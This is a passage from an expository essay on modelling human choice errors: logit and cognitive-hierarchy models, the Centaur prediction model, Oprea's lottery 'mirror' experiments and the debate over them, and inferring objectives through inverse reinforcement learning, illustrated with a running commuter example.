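| Cognitive hierarchy | 44% | 9% |
| Logit reply to random play | 73% | 7% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with logit noise | 73% | 18% |

In one game from these experiments, the player's three actions earn an average of 40, 33 and 63 points against an opponent who chooses at random. With the parameters estimated from the real data, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts choice shares of 20%, 20% and 60%, because in that model only players who choose at random take the first two actions. The logit model predicts 29%, 25% and 46%. It accounts for the fact that players are more likely to make a 23-point mistake than a 30-point one.

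The successful model still contains a psychological error, since real opponents do not choose at random. But adding further levels of reasoning barely improved its predictions and made it more flexible. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang suspect that these levels would matter more for people who had learned from playing the games several times.

The larger study of games by Zhu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Once they let the noise vary from game to game, also letting the depth of reasoning vary added only one percentage point of completeness. Changes in how noisily people chose their own action mattered more than changes in how noisy they expected their opponent to be. A modeller can therefore capture most of what a constant-noise model misses without a list of separate biases.

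These percentages are not comparable with those for lotteries because the baseline for games is random choice, which is easy to beat, while the one for lotteries already assumes that people understand average payouts.

### Predictors with no theory built in

Large data sets let researchers look for errors that no existing theory describes. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study of about 10,000 problems in which people chose between two gambles. They trained neural networks that had to follow the form of a theory, such as expected utility or prospect theory, but could learn any shape for its value and weighting functions. A network predicted choices better when it could also let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble. This suggests that no single pair of value and weighting functions describes how people value gambles in every problem.

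In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) modelled other choices besides gambles. They took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has done so far.

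Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. These figures correspond to probabilities of roughly 64% and 57% for the choices people actually made. Centaur did better in every experiment but one.

The specialised models were at a disadvantage, however, because the researchers gave each one a single set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to adapt to that person's habits. Some of Centaur's lead may therefore come from having more information about each participant, rather than from a better account of how people in general approach the task.

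Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data. In one, people repeatedly chose among three options with uncertain rewards. Centaur scored 0.42 on this task (lower is better), while a specialised model fitted to a similar two-option task scored 0.98, only a little better than the 1.10 expected from random guessing. Unlike the test on new participants, this result shows that the training carried over to a new situation.

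Critics have questioned what Centaur learned. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it still beat specialised models without the task description, but did worse than them on some tasks without the history of choices. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition* (2025) describes a test on four tasks in which the instructions were always to answer "J". A model that followed them should have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks. It did better with the true instructions, so it does not ignore instructions altogether.

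This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to predict what people will do if the rewards change. A forecast that relies on people repeating their past behaviour, like the forecast that the commuter will take the motorway, can be accurate while the task stays the same.

Other critics argue that predicting behaviour does not explain it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that the system lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly when experimenters make simple changes to a task. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think.

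Binz and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They present Centaur as a step towards a theory and show how it can help to build one. In one example, people saw four experts' ratings of two products and chose between them. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert's rating to break ties. This rule predicted choices much less well than Centaur did. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and found that people sometimes followed the better expert even when there was no tie. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and this simple model fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

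A modeller can use a flexible predictor as a benchmark without believing that it thinks like a person. If both models had the same information and the flexible predictor does much better than the objective-based model, some of the agent's errors are predictable, and the modeller can look for them where the two models' predictions differ.

### Moving to new settings

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested how well models carry over from one group of people to another. It used lottery prices from 44 groups in 14 papers to compare expected utility and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods that assume no economic theory. When the models were trained and tested within the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The differences were small. Compared with the error of a random forest,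 a method that averages many decision trees, prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times as large and expected utility's was 1.21 times as large.

The researchers then trained each model on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the second group. In the best cases, prospect theory and the random forest did equally well, both with a ratio of 1.02 at the 5th percentile. The random forest did much worse in the bad cases, with a ratio of 6.42 at the 95th percentile, compared with 2.62 for prospect theory.

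An example adapted from their paper shows why. Suppose the only training data point is that people value an even chance of £10 or nothing at £3. The modeller must then predict how much people would value a lottery that pays £20 with a 10% chance and £10 otherwise. An expected utility model with its utility curve fitted to that answer predicts just under £11. A decision tree trained on the same single answer predicts £3, which is less than the smallest prize.

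The flexible methods had more difficulty with new lotteries than with new people. In 30 of the groups, each from a different country, participants had priced nearly the same set of lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues used only those groups, the ranges of error were almost identical for all the methods. The random forest did especially badly when every lottery in its training data had the same pair of prizes, because it could not learn how people respond to different amounts.

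Broader training data can reduce this disadvantage. The gap narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained the models on three groups instead of one, and Centaur, which was trained on 160 experiments, transferred better than the specialised models in the tasks where Binz and colleagues compared them. A simple economic model is therefore safest when the modeller has narrow data and the new situation lies outside it. Having a theory isn't enough to make a model safe, since the specialised model scored near random on the three-option task.

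### Choosing a model for the job

A traffic planner with several years of records from roadworks days may not need a theory. If next week's roadworks resemble earlier ones, the average traffic on those earlier days is a good forecast, for the same reason that a table of average answers predicts lottery prices well. A flexible predictor can forecast traffic when there are too many kinds of day for a table, and it can often use details that a simple model omits.

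The records contain no case similar to a road that doesn't exist yet, so the planner needs to know the drivers' objective. The parameter for overlooked announcements is worth keeping if the planner can measure it on earlier roadworks days and has reason to expect it to stay the same. Adding several more biases would make past records easier to fit without giving the planner much more confidence about the new road.

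The size and direction of the error also matter. A company selling £7 tickets with a 5% chance of winning £100 needs to account for probability weighting, because a model in which people care only about average payouts predicts few sales. Someone forecasting how people will play an unfamiliar game can start with payoffs and noise, and allow more noise in harder games. Researchers have trained algorithms to predict specific errors by judges, doctors and chess players, and these predictions can show which decisions to review.

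None of these comparisons can show whether the predicted behaviour is a mistake. Prospect theory predicts that people will pay £7 for the ticket whether they misjudge a 5% chance or enjoy the hope of winning.

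## Telling a mistake from a preference

Suppose a friend asks whether to pay £7 for a ticket with a 5% chance of winning £100. Prospect theory, fitted to the Zurich students' answers, gives the small chance extra weight and puts the ticket's value at £10.20. If the extra weight reflects something the friend wants, such as the pleasure of hoping, the ticket is worth £3.20 more than it costs. If it is an error, a helpful adviser would use the true probability instead. That lowers the value to about £5.40, so the friend should not buy the ticket.

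Both readings predict the same purchases, so a company deciding how many tickets to print can ignore the difference. But someone who wants to help the buyer has to decide whether the extra weight is part of the buyer's objective or a mistake. One way to find out is to look for the same behaviour in a task where no reasonable preference could produce it.

### Lotteries with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes of money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay out its contents. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a *mirror*, the experimenter would pay the average amount across all 100 boxes. This mirror pays $22.50 for certain, so valuing it at any other amount is a mistake, whatever someone's attitude to risk.

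Each of the 184 people in the main experiment valued 12 lotteries and 12 mirrors. They chose between each one and a series of sure amounts, and the point at which they switched gave their valuation. With lotteries, they acted as if small chances were larger and large chances smaller, as prospect theory predicts. They did much the same with mirrors, where there were no chances to misjudge. On average, this pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong.

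People who showed these patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to show them strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Easier arithmetic, such as 4 boxes instead of 100, made little difference, so Oprea suspects that people were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem rather than the effort of doing the sums. The mirror patterns were weaker among students playing for five times the money, at 82% and 54% of their strength in lotteries.

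Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated things, and that policymakers should not treat that behaviour as a guide to what people want. People may still have real attitudes to risk, but Oprea claims that their valuations of lotteries do not reliably reveal them.

### Were the participants confused?

In February 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu circulated a reanalysis of Oprea's data, which Simonsohn describes on the blog Data Colada. They found that 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the 25% who got them all right, the median valuation of a mirror matched what it paid, while the median valuation of a lottery followed prospect theory. Some of the participants who made errors had probably mistaken the mirrors for lotteries.

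Careless answers could also have produced the pattern. Values picked at random between $0 and $25 average $12.50, which is too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50, so noise again looks like a preference. Simonsohn reports that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. A later paper, announced in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, also attributes the mirror results mainly to random choices by people who made this kind of error.

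Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects to the use of medians. Even among people who made no errors, the mean valuation of mirrors differed from the mirrors' true worth in the direction prospect theory predicts, in every task that tests for this pattern. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to train people, who had to correct each wrong answer before moving on. The error rate fell by more than half over the course of the mirror questions.

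The two statistics are compatible. Suppose six out of ten people correctly value a mirror at $22.50, and the other four give random answers that average $12.50. The median is $22.50 because most people got it right, while the mean is only $18.50 because the errors lean in one direction.

It is harder to establish whether the same errors explain how people value lotteries. Oprea relies mainly on the correlation between the two tasks, which remains about as strong among people who made no errors in training. Simonsohn replies that people who answer one task carelessly will tend to answer the other carelessly too. Oprea accepts this and says the mirrors were meant to detect such shortcuts. They therefore agree on much about the cause, and disagree more about whether such shortcuts were as common in earlier studies. The high rate of incoherent answers in Oprea's experiment suggests that it was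 unusually confusing.

Simple choices avoid part of this problem. If people choose between $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25, random answers cannot create a majority for the lottery. In Wu's experiment with choices of this kind, people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors. However, only about half of them took the 10% lottery, fewer than prospect theory would suggest. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries, so this evidence is mixed as well.

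### What the word "preference" means

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding but rejects the inference that prospect theory does not describe preferences. Economists usually say that people prefer whatever they choose, even if the choice is irrational, but Oprea uses "preference" only for the ranking that should count when judging someone's welfare. Wakker argues that the claim is not new in Oprea's sense, because Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that some of prospect theory's consequences were "normatively unacceptable". In the usual sense the claim is wrong, because people do make these choices.

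Kahneman and Tversky also looked beyond risk, drawing on how people perceive changes in brightness, loudness and temperature. Finding the same pattern in mirrors therefore supports their theory as a description of behaviour, and complexity may help to explain why the theory works.

Wakker is right that Oprea's results give modellers no reason to stop using prospect theory for prediction. The results do matter for advice, on which Wakker and Oprea largely agree. Wakker cites his earlier work with Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto, which estimates the distortions in people's choices and removes them to recover their true tastes, just as the adviser lowered the ticket's value from £10.20 to £5.40. But this correction helps the buyer only if the extra weight is an error.

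### Improvable choices

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested three ways of finding such errors in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice *improvable* if a planner who had the same information, knew exactly what the person wanted and could perfectly work out the best option would have chosen differently. An improvable choice is therefore a mistake relative to the person's true objective.

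Improvable choices include all mistakes and some choices that are not mistakes. The sofa shopper may be sensible to stop after seven steps, but the shopper's estimate at that point is still improvable, because someone who could do the calculation without effort would get closer to the sofa's value. Bernheim and colleagues prefer the broader term because it is hard to tell whether a shortcut was the best one available.

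An analyst who wants to learn someone's objective can set aside the choices that a test flags as improvable and use the rest. A test that misses some bad choices can still be useful, because another test may catch them. False alarms do more damage, because they lead the analyst to discard evidence of what the person wants and could lead a government to overrule a choice that was right for the person who made it.

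Some claims that people are making a mistake can't be tested. An analyst can show that people have their facts wrong if they drink too many sugary drinks because they don't know the health risks. But if they know all the consequences and still think the drinks are worth it, no fact can prove that they should want something else.

### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues applied the tests to people's dislike of small risks. In a typical problem, people chose between a 50% chance of $30 and a sure payment of either $14 or $16. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take the sure payment half the time, since it was better in half the problems. People took it about three-quarters of the time. This is hard to explain with standard theory, which implies that people should be almost indifferent to risks this small.

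To check understanding, the researchers asked people to write down the chance and payment for each ticket colour in the lottery. They also had people rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The last test, *pattern matching*, used riskless versions of the problems, much like Oprea's mirrors. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which people had to work out from a formula.

| Test | How often people took the sure or "safe" option | What an analyst would conclude |
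|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | 75% when they described the options correctly, 67% when they did not | Misunderstanding does not explain the caution |
| Asking for confidence | 78% when confidence was at least 50, 43% when it was lower | Taking the risk looks like the error |
| Pattern matching | 76% in risky problems, 64% in riskless ones | Avoiding the risk looks like the error |

The last two conclusions contradict each other, so Bernheim and colleagues examined what each test was measuring.

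People who were less than fully sure of a choice were asked why. In half of the risky choices, the top reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly, which someone can worry about even when they were right to take the gamble. Only 22% of the top reasons implied that the person could have chosen better.

Enke and Graeber (2026) argue in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* that this answer is ambiguous. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. When the unknown payout was the main reason for doubt, people said in 74% of answers that it had made them unsure which option they preferred. People therefore seem to understand the confidence question better than Bernheim and colleagues suggest.

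But low confidence is not a reliable sign of error in general, as Enke and Graeber say. They acknowledge that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise on this point, and say they meant to infer mistakes only where several kinds of evidence agreed. They suggest that many anomalies reflect imperfect information about one's own tastes. Someone who doesn't know exactly how much they dislike risk may choose as well as they can and still feel unsure, and a planner with the same information could not choose any better.

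With pattern matching, the problem was instead that people often mistook the riskless problems for risky ones. They took the "safe" option 71% of the time when their own descriptions of the options showed this confusion, but 53% of the time, close to the correct 50%, when they recognised that there was no risk. In a version modelled on Oprea's design, a reminder that the task involved no risk lowered the figure from 60% to 53%. The reminder did not change how cautious people were in the risky problems.

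These results also bear on Oprea's defence of the original experiment. If training errors were only a sign of low effort, people who answered the training questions correctly should have been less cautious in the risky problems too. They were slightly more cautious, taking the sure payment 77% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. Training errors also predicted later confusion, even though people had received corrections. In Oprea's own data, by contrast, people with more training errors deviated more in both lotteries and mirrors. But careless answers resemble prospect theory when people are asked for valuations, as in Oprea's main experiment, and not when they make simple choices, as in the experiment by Bernheim and colleagues.

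Bernheim and colleagues conclude only that confidence ratings and pattern matching, in their current form, cannot show that people's caution in the risky task was a mistake. Showing that people confused the two tasks does not prove that this caution was a real preference.

### Which choices to set aside

For now, checking understanding is the safest of the three. The modeller lists the facts the choice depends on, asks people about them when they choose, and excludes the choices of those who have them wrong. The modeller could ask the friend with the £7 ticket how many tickets in 100 win. If the friend says 10, the purchase is weak evidence of how much they enjoy hoping. If the friend correctly says 5 and still wants the ticket, the modeller should provisionally treat the £2 above the average payout as part of the objective.

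This check misses many mistakes. In the riskless problems, where Bernheim and colleagues knew the right answer, people chose correctly 97% of the time after describing the options correctly and 65% of the time after describing them wrongly. But about a quarter of the wrong choices followed a perfect description. Some of these people may have distrusted their arithmetic and picked the option that needed none. The check would probably miss more mistakes in risky problems, where there are more ways to go wrong. A commuter who can state the delay on each road but still takes the motorway out of habit would pass it.

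Adding questions to the understanding check helps only up to a point. Someone who cares about a lottery's average payout needs to know it, but testing everyone on it will wrongly flag people who don't use it. Contradictory choices can reveal some of the remaining errors. For example, a few people chose a lottery over a sure $16 but chose a sure $14 over the same lottery. The understanding check flagged only a quarter of these reversals. But people who are nearly indifferent can also reverse their choices, so a reversal is a reason to look more closely and doesn't prove a mistake.

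The other two tests can also suggest what to investigate next. If someone reports low confidence, the modeller can ask whether they were unsure what the options meant, which checks understanding more directly than a general confidence rating does. A match between risky and riskless behaviour is worth pursuing if it persists among people who know which task they are doing.

The modeller needs stronger evidence that a choice is a mistake when the response would prevent people from making it. Telling the friend the odds, or putting up a larger roadworks sign, does little harm if the choice was already right, because the person can still make it. Banning the ticket or closing the motorway would remove that option, and a correct forecast of what people will choose is not enough to justify doing so.

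## Inferring the objective from imperfect behaviour

A company that makes a navigation app can record which roads drivers take but not what they want. A logit model predicts behaviour from an objective, so to infer what drivers want, the company has to use such a model in reverse and look for an objective that would have produced the recorded behaviour. The objective it infers depends on how it assumes drivers choose, because that assumption determines which choices it counts as mistakes.

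### Two fields with one formula

Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Machine-learning researchers took it up in about 2000 and call it *inverse reinforcement learning*. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same model. A person makes a series of choices, each of which can affect the options that follow. The value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

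Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × average of V(next situation)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate *reward*, the machine-learning term for the payoffs that make up the objective. V is the value of being in the next situation, and β, a number just below 1, discounts the future. The person then chooses by the logit rule, using Q as the value of each action.

To estimate the rewards, the analyst guesses them, works out how someone with those rewards would choose, and adjusts the guess to fit the data. In one common method, if real drivers average 12 km of motorway per trip and simulated drivers average 9, the analyst raises the reward for motorways until the averages match. This method gives the same estimate as choosing the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, which is what economists usually do. Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied it to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in 2008, and their model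 correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data they had not used to fit it.

Economists usually treat the noise in the logit rule as reasons for a choice that the analyst cannot see. In machine learning, the noise represents the agent's errors in some models and a preference for varying its choices in others.

They also want the objective for different reasons. Economists mainly want to forecast the effects of untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and rarely changed the rate, so its records cannot show directly what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to infer what they wanted, then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

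Machine-learning researchers infer objectives mainly to give them to machines, because an objective for a task such as scrambling an egg is hard to write down. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips to estimate a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences, and its recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16–24%.

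### What choices cannot reveal

On ordinary days the commuter takes the motorway 73% of the time. Under the logit rule,

ln(0.73 / 0.27) = 1.0 = λ × gap in value

so these choices reveal only the product of the precision and the gap. The commuter could be fairly careful about a gap worth 2 minutes (λ = 0.5) or careless about one worth 10 minutes (λ = 0.1). Analysts often set the precision to 1 and measure rewards in whatever units result. This is harmless for ranking the roads, but it does not tell an official how much the commuter would gain from a better one.

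The analyst can recover the precision from a choice where the gap is known. If the two roads differ only in journey time, the precision λ is 0.5 per minute. If the commuter also chooses a scenic road over an equally fast dull one 88% of the time, the log odds are 2.0, so the scenery is worth 4 minutes. But if scenery is harder to judge than time and the precision falls to 0.25, the same choices imply that the scenery is worth 8 minutes.

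A second ambiguity arises when choices come in sequence. Suppose the commuter can drive to work through a village or around it. An analyst could add 20 minutes' worth of reward for taking the village road and subtract the same amount for driving on from the village. Ignoring discounting, the two adjustments cancel on every trip, so the original and adjusted objectives predict the same routes. Then the council diverts the village road to bypass the village and lead straight to work. The adjusted objective now includes the bonus without the deduction. If the diverted road is 15 minutes slower than the other route, the adjusted objective still predicts that the commuter will take it, while the original predicts that they will take the other route.

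This adjustment is an example of *reward shaping*. In general, if *h* is any function of the situation, the rewards

r(s, a) + β × average of h(next situation) − h(s)

lead to exactly the same behaviour as r(s, a), as long as actions keep the same consequences. In the example, *h* is 20 in the village and zero everywhere else.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that once the analyst fixes the precision, all the objectives that fit the choices equally well differ only by an adjustment of this kind. One of them is simply the logarithm of each choice probability. For the commuter it gives the motorway −0.31 and the back road −1.31, a difference of 1.0. This objective fits any behaviour perfectly and explains none of it. Yet van der Laan and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare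 how well different ways of choosing would serve the agent while the environment stays the same, and they show how to put confidence intervals on the comparison. Those intervals assume that the logit model is correct, so they do not cover the risk that the analyst has mistaken a habit for a preference.

To predict behaviour in a changed environment, the analyst needs more information. The analyst can fix the value of one action in every situation, as Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang did for readers of serialised fiction by setting the value of giving up the story to zero. If the fixed value is wrong, the model will still fit the data perfectly but may give wrong forecasts. The analyst can instead watch the same agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, which can identify the rewards up to a constant.

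### Beliefs that look like preferences

Analysts in both fields usually assume that people know how the world works, including the chances of each outcome. Suppose the commuter misses the announcement about roadworks and takes the motorway 73% of the time, as on any other day, although it is now 8 minutes slower than the back road. An analyst who assumes that the commuter knew about the roadworks will conclude that the motorway is still worth 2 minutes more to the commuter than the back road, and therefore that the commuter likes motorways enough to accept 10 extra minutes of driving.

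The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed might infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, a commuter who takes the motorway despite roadworks may not know about them, or may love motorways. These explanations lead to different forecasts of what the commuter will do after receiving a text message about the roadworks. With a precision of 0.5, a commuter who had only lacked the information would take the motorway about 2% of the time, while one who loved motorways would still take it 73% of the time.

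Occasionally the analyst knows the objective and can infer the beliefs instead. Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied where professional tennis players aim their serves, reasonably assuming that players want to win. They concluded that the players served less well than they could have because they misjudged how serve direction affected their chances of winning. Most choices outside sport have less obvious objectives.

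### Why any objective can fit any behaviour

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows which rule turns the objective into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The rule, which they call a *planner*, takes a reward function and produces a plan of what to do in every situation, so it includes all of the person's biases as well as their skill. The analyst has to infer both the planner and the reward function from the plan.

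Suppose the commuter takes the motorway every day, including roadworks days. At least four explanations fit:

| Planner | Rewards | Best road on ordinary days | Best road on roadworks days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | Motorway 1, back road 0 | Motorway | Motorway |
| Ignores the rewards | Both 0 | Either | Either |
| Picks the lowest reward | Motorway −1, back road 0 | Back road | Back road |
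| Picks the faster road but misses announcements | Higher for shorter journeys | Motorway | Back road |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour, but they have different implications for what an app should do. The first three can be constructed for any behaviour. The analyst can assume perfect choice and assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation, or reverse both the rewards and the planner. The second explanation uses a planner that produces the observed plan whatever the reward function is, which proves that behaviour alone cannot rule out any objective.

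More data will not solve the problem, because the proof already assumes the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking the person does not solve it either, since speaking is also behaviour. The analyst still has to assume that the commuter's statement "I want to get home quickly" is evidence of what the commuter wants.

A machine that acts on the wrong objective could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, some possible objective would make its losses at least half the worst possible.

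### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any planner and rewards that fit the behaviour also contain a description of it, because running the planner on the rewards produces the behaviour. The shortest program for the pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
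2. A program that describes the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of the first three explanations. For example, one line can assign a reward of 1 to each observed action. These explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be.
3. A sensible explanation probably needs more. It has to specify how strong each bias is, for whom and in which situations, and people disagree about these details even when they agree about the behaviour.

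The first two steps are a proof, provided that the programming language can express operations such as "pick the largest" briefly. The third is an informal argument, but even if it is wrong, the sensible explanation can be only slightly shorter than the others. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. Putting minus signs in front of the commuter's rewards and the planner barely lengthens the program, but it turns a commuter who wants short journeys into one who wants long ones and is very bad at getting them.

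The analyst therefore needs assumptions about what people want, or how well they pursue it, that observation cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Even the weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the planner that picks the lowest reward. Knowing that the commuter wants short journeys on other trips makes it more plausible that they want one today. People often agree about what someone was trying to do and where that person went wrong, so they must rely on assumptions like these.

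An experiment in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives some idea of what people assume when they infer a goal from imperfect behaviour. Participants watched an animated figure move through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. In one animation, the figure used a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the two other keys it could have reached, and got stuck at the second door. People identified the red gem as its goal as soon as it opened the first door. At that moment, a model with logit noise lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of a yellow gem that needed no key, because a good planner who wanted the red gem would not have wasted the key.

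Alanqary and colleagues built another model, in which the figure plans only a few steps ahead and sometimes makes a wrong move. Its inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's across all 16 animations. The noise model did slightly better than this one when the figure took a wrong step and corrected itself, but much worse when the plan was mistaken.

### Doing better than the person

Paul Christiano has argued that a machine needs a model of human error to do more than imitate people, writing that "the error model isn't an afterthought". Even with unlimited computing power and a complete list of what a person would do in every situation, a machine without such a model could only copy that person, mistakes included. To do better, it needs a way to identify which parts of the behaviour to leave out.

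The usual way of improving a model does not help here, because a more accurate model of the behaviour reproduces the mistakes more accurately. Christiano also doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour as a whole.

This is the strongest argument against leaving errors out of a model. On roadworks days, an app that copied the commuter would recommend the motorway, and so would an app that inferred an objective with only logit noise, because it would have inferred a strong preference for motorways. Only an app whose model allowed for missed announcements would recommend the back road.

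The argument is much weaker where the departures are noise. A model with an objective and logit noise, fitted to the commuter's trips on ordinary days, correctly identifies that the commuter wants the faster road. An app using the model can recommend that road every time, and so do better than the commuter without any list of specific mistakes.

Christiano accepts that treating human error as simple noise has worked well enough in narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally, and he expects it to work for driving from one place to another. It probably would not work for designing a city, running a company or choosing government policy, where people's decisions have wide effects and their mistakes are harder to recognise. A machine that only needs to match an expert can also do so without learning the expert's exact objective. Rawat and Rust explain that if rewards depend on a fixed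 list of features, such as distance and hills, a machine that matches the expert's total for each feature will do as well as the expert, even if it never learns how much each feature matters.

### What a wrong error model costs

Steinhardt and Evans simulated the problem with a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort, and the reward for finishing is unknown and shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day.

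After Alice had gone six days without writing the paper, an algorithm that assumed rational choice with noise assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally wrote it, the algorithm attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise, and after nine days of evidence its estimate of how much she cared was roughly back where it had started. A second algorithm, which allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, never assigned a high probability to the possibility that she did not care.

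A model with the wrong objective can also predict behaviour very well. Suppose someone studies for 99 days and sits an exam on the hundredth. A model in which the person loves studying will predict 99% of their days correctly. A model in which they study to pass the exam could predict every day correctly, but a small mistake about how studying leads to passing might reduce its accuracy below 99%. An analyst who chose between the two by accuracy would then pick the wrong objective.

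Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much modelling a person's bias incorrectly harms inference, using a wider range of biases. They simulated people because an estimate can't be checked against a real person's true objective. Each simulated person had one bias, such as optimism, short-sightedness or an exaggerated sense of control, and acted in a small artificial world where the true rewards were one of 64 possibilities. An algorithm then estimated the rewards from the person's behaviour. Its estimates were often much worse when it modelled a biased person as rational but noisy than when it used the correct model. In some cases they were worse than its initial guess, made before it had any behaviour to learn from.

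The error model did not have to be exact. In many cases, an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. This suggests that an analyst who knows the commuter sometimes misses announcements should model this, even without knowing whether the commuter misses half of them or three-quarters.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

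Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about the objective than perfect behaviour, provided the algorithm knows the bias. In a driving simulation, a driver approached two cars and could merge between them. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whether or not they cared a lot about speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their objective. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed. Watching a short-sighted driver removed about half of the uncertainty about which of four possible objectives the driver had.

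Noise has the same advantage. If the commuter always took the faster road, an analyst would learn only which road was faster. Because the commuter sometimes takes the slower one, and does so less often as the difference in travel time grows, the analyst can also infer the size of that difference from how often the commuter takes each road. But the analyst must know the commuter's precision to do this. Chan and colleagues likewise gave their algorithm the correct bias, which was easy to do because they obtained their results in simulations.

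### How accurate the error model has to be

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong and Bhatia prove that an error model can be almost right and still lead to an arbitrarily wrong estimate of the rewards if the remaining bias is of an especially harmful kind. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the estimated rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model lowers the limit on how wrong the estimate can be. They checked these results on control tasks with simulated and human data.

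The logit rule shows how a small error can matter a great deal in one case and very little in another. With a precision of 0.5 per minute, these choice shares imply the following gaps:

| Share choosing the motorway | Implied gap |
|---|---|
| 73.0% | 2.0 minutes |
| 73.9% | 2.1 minutes |
| 99.0% | 9.2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 13.8 minutes |

The share rises by 0.9 percentage points in both pairs, but the implied gap rises by about 0.1 minutes in the first and 4.6 in the second. The possible error grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. An analyst should therefore be cautious about inferring strong preferences from options that people almost never choose, because a few accidental choices can change the estimate.

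### Learning the errors from data

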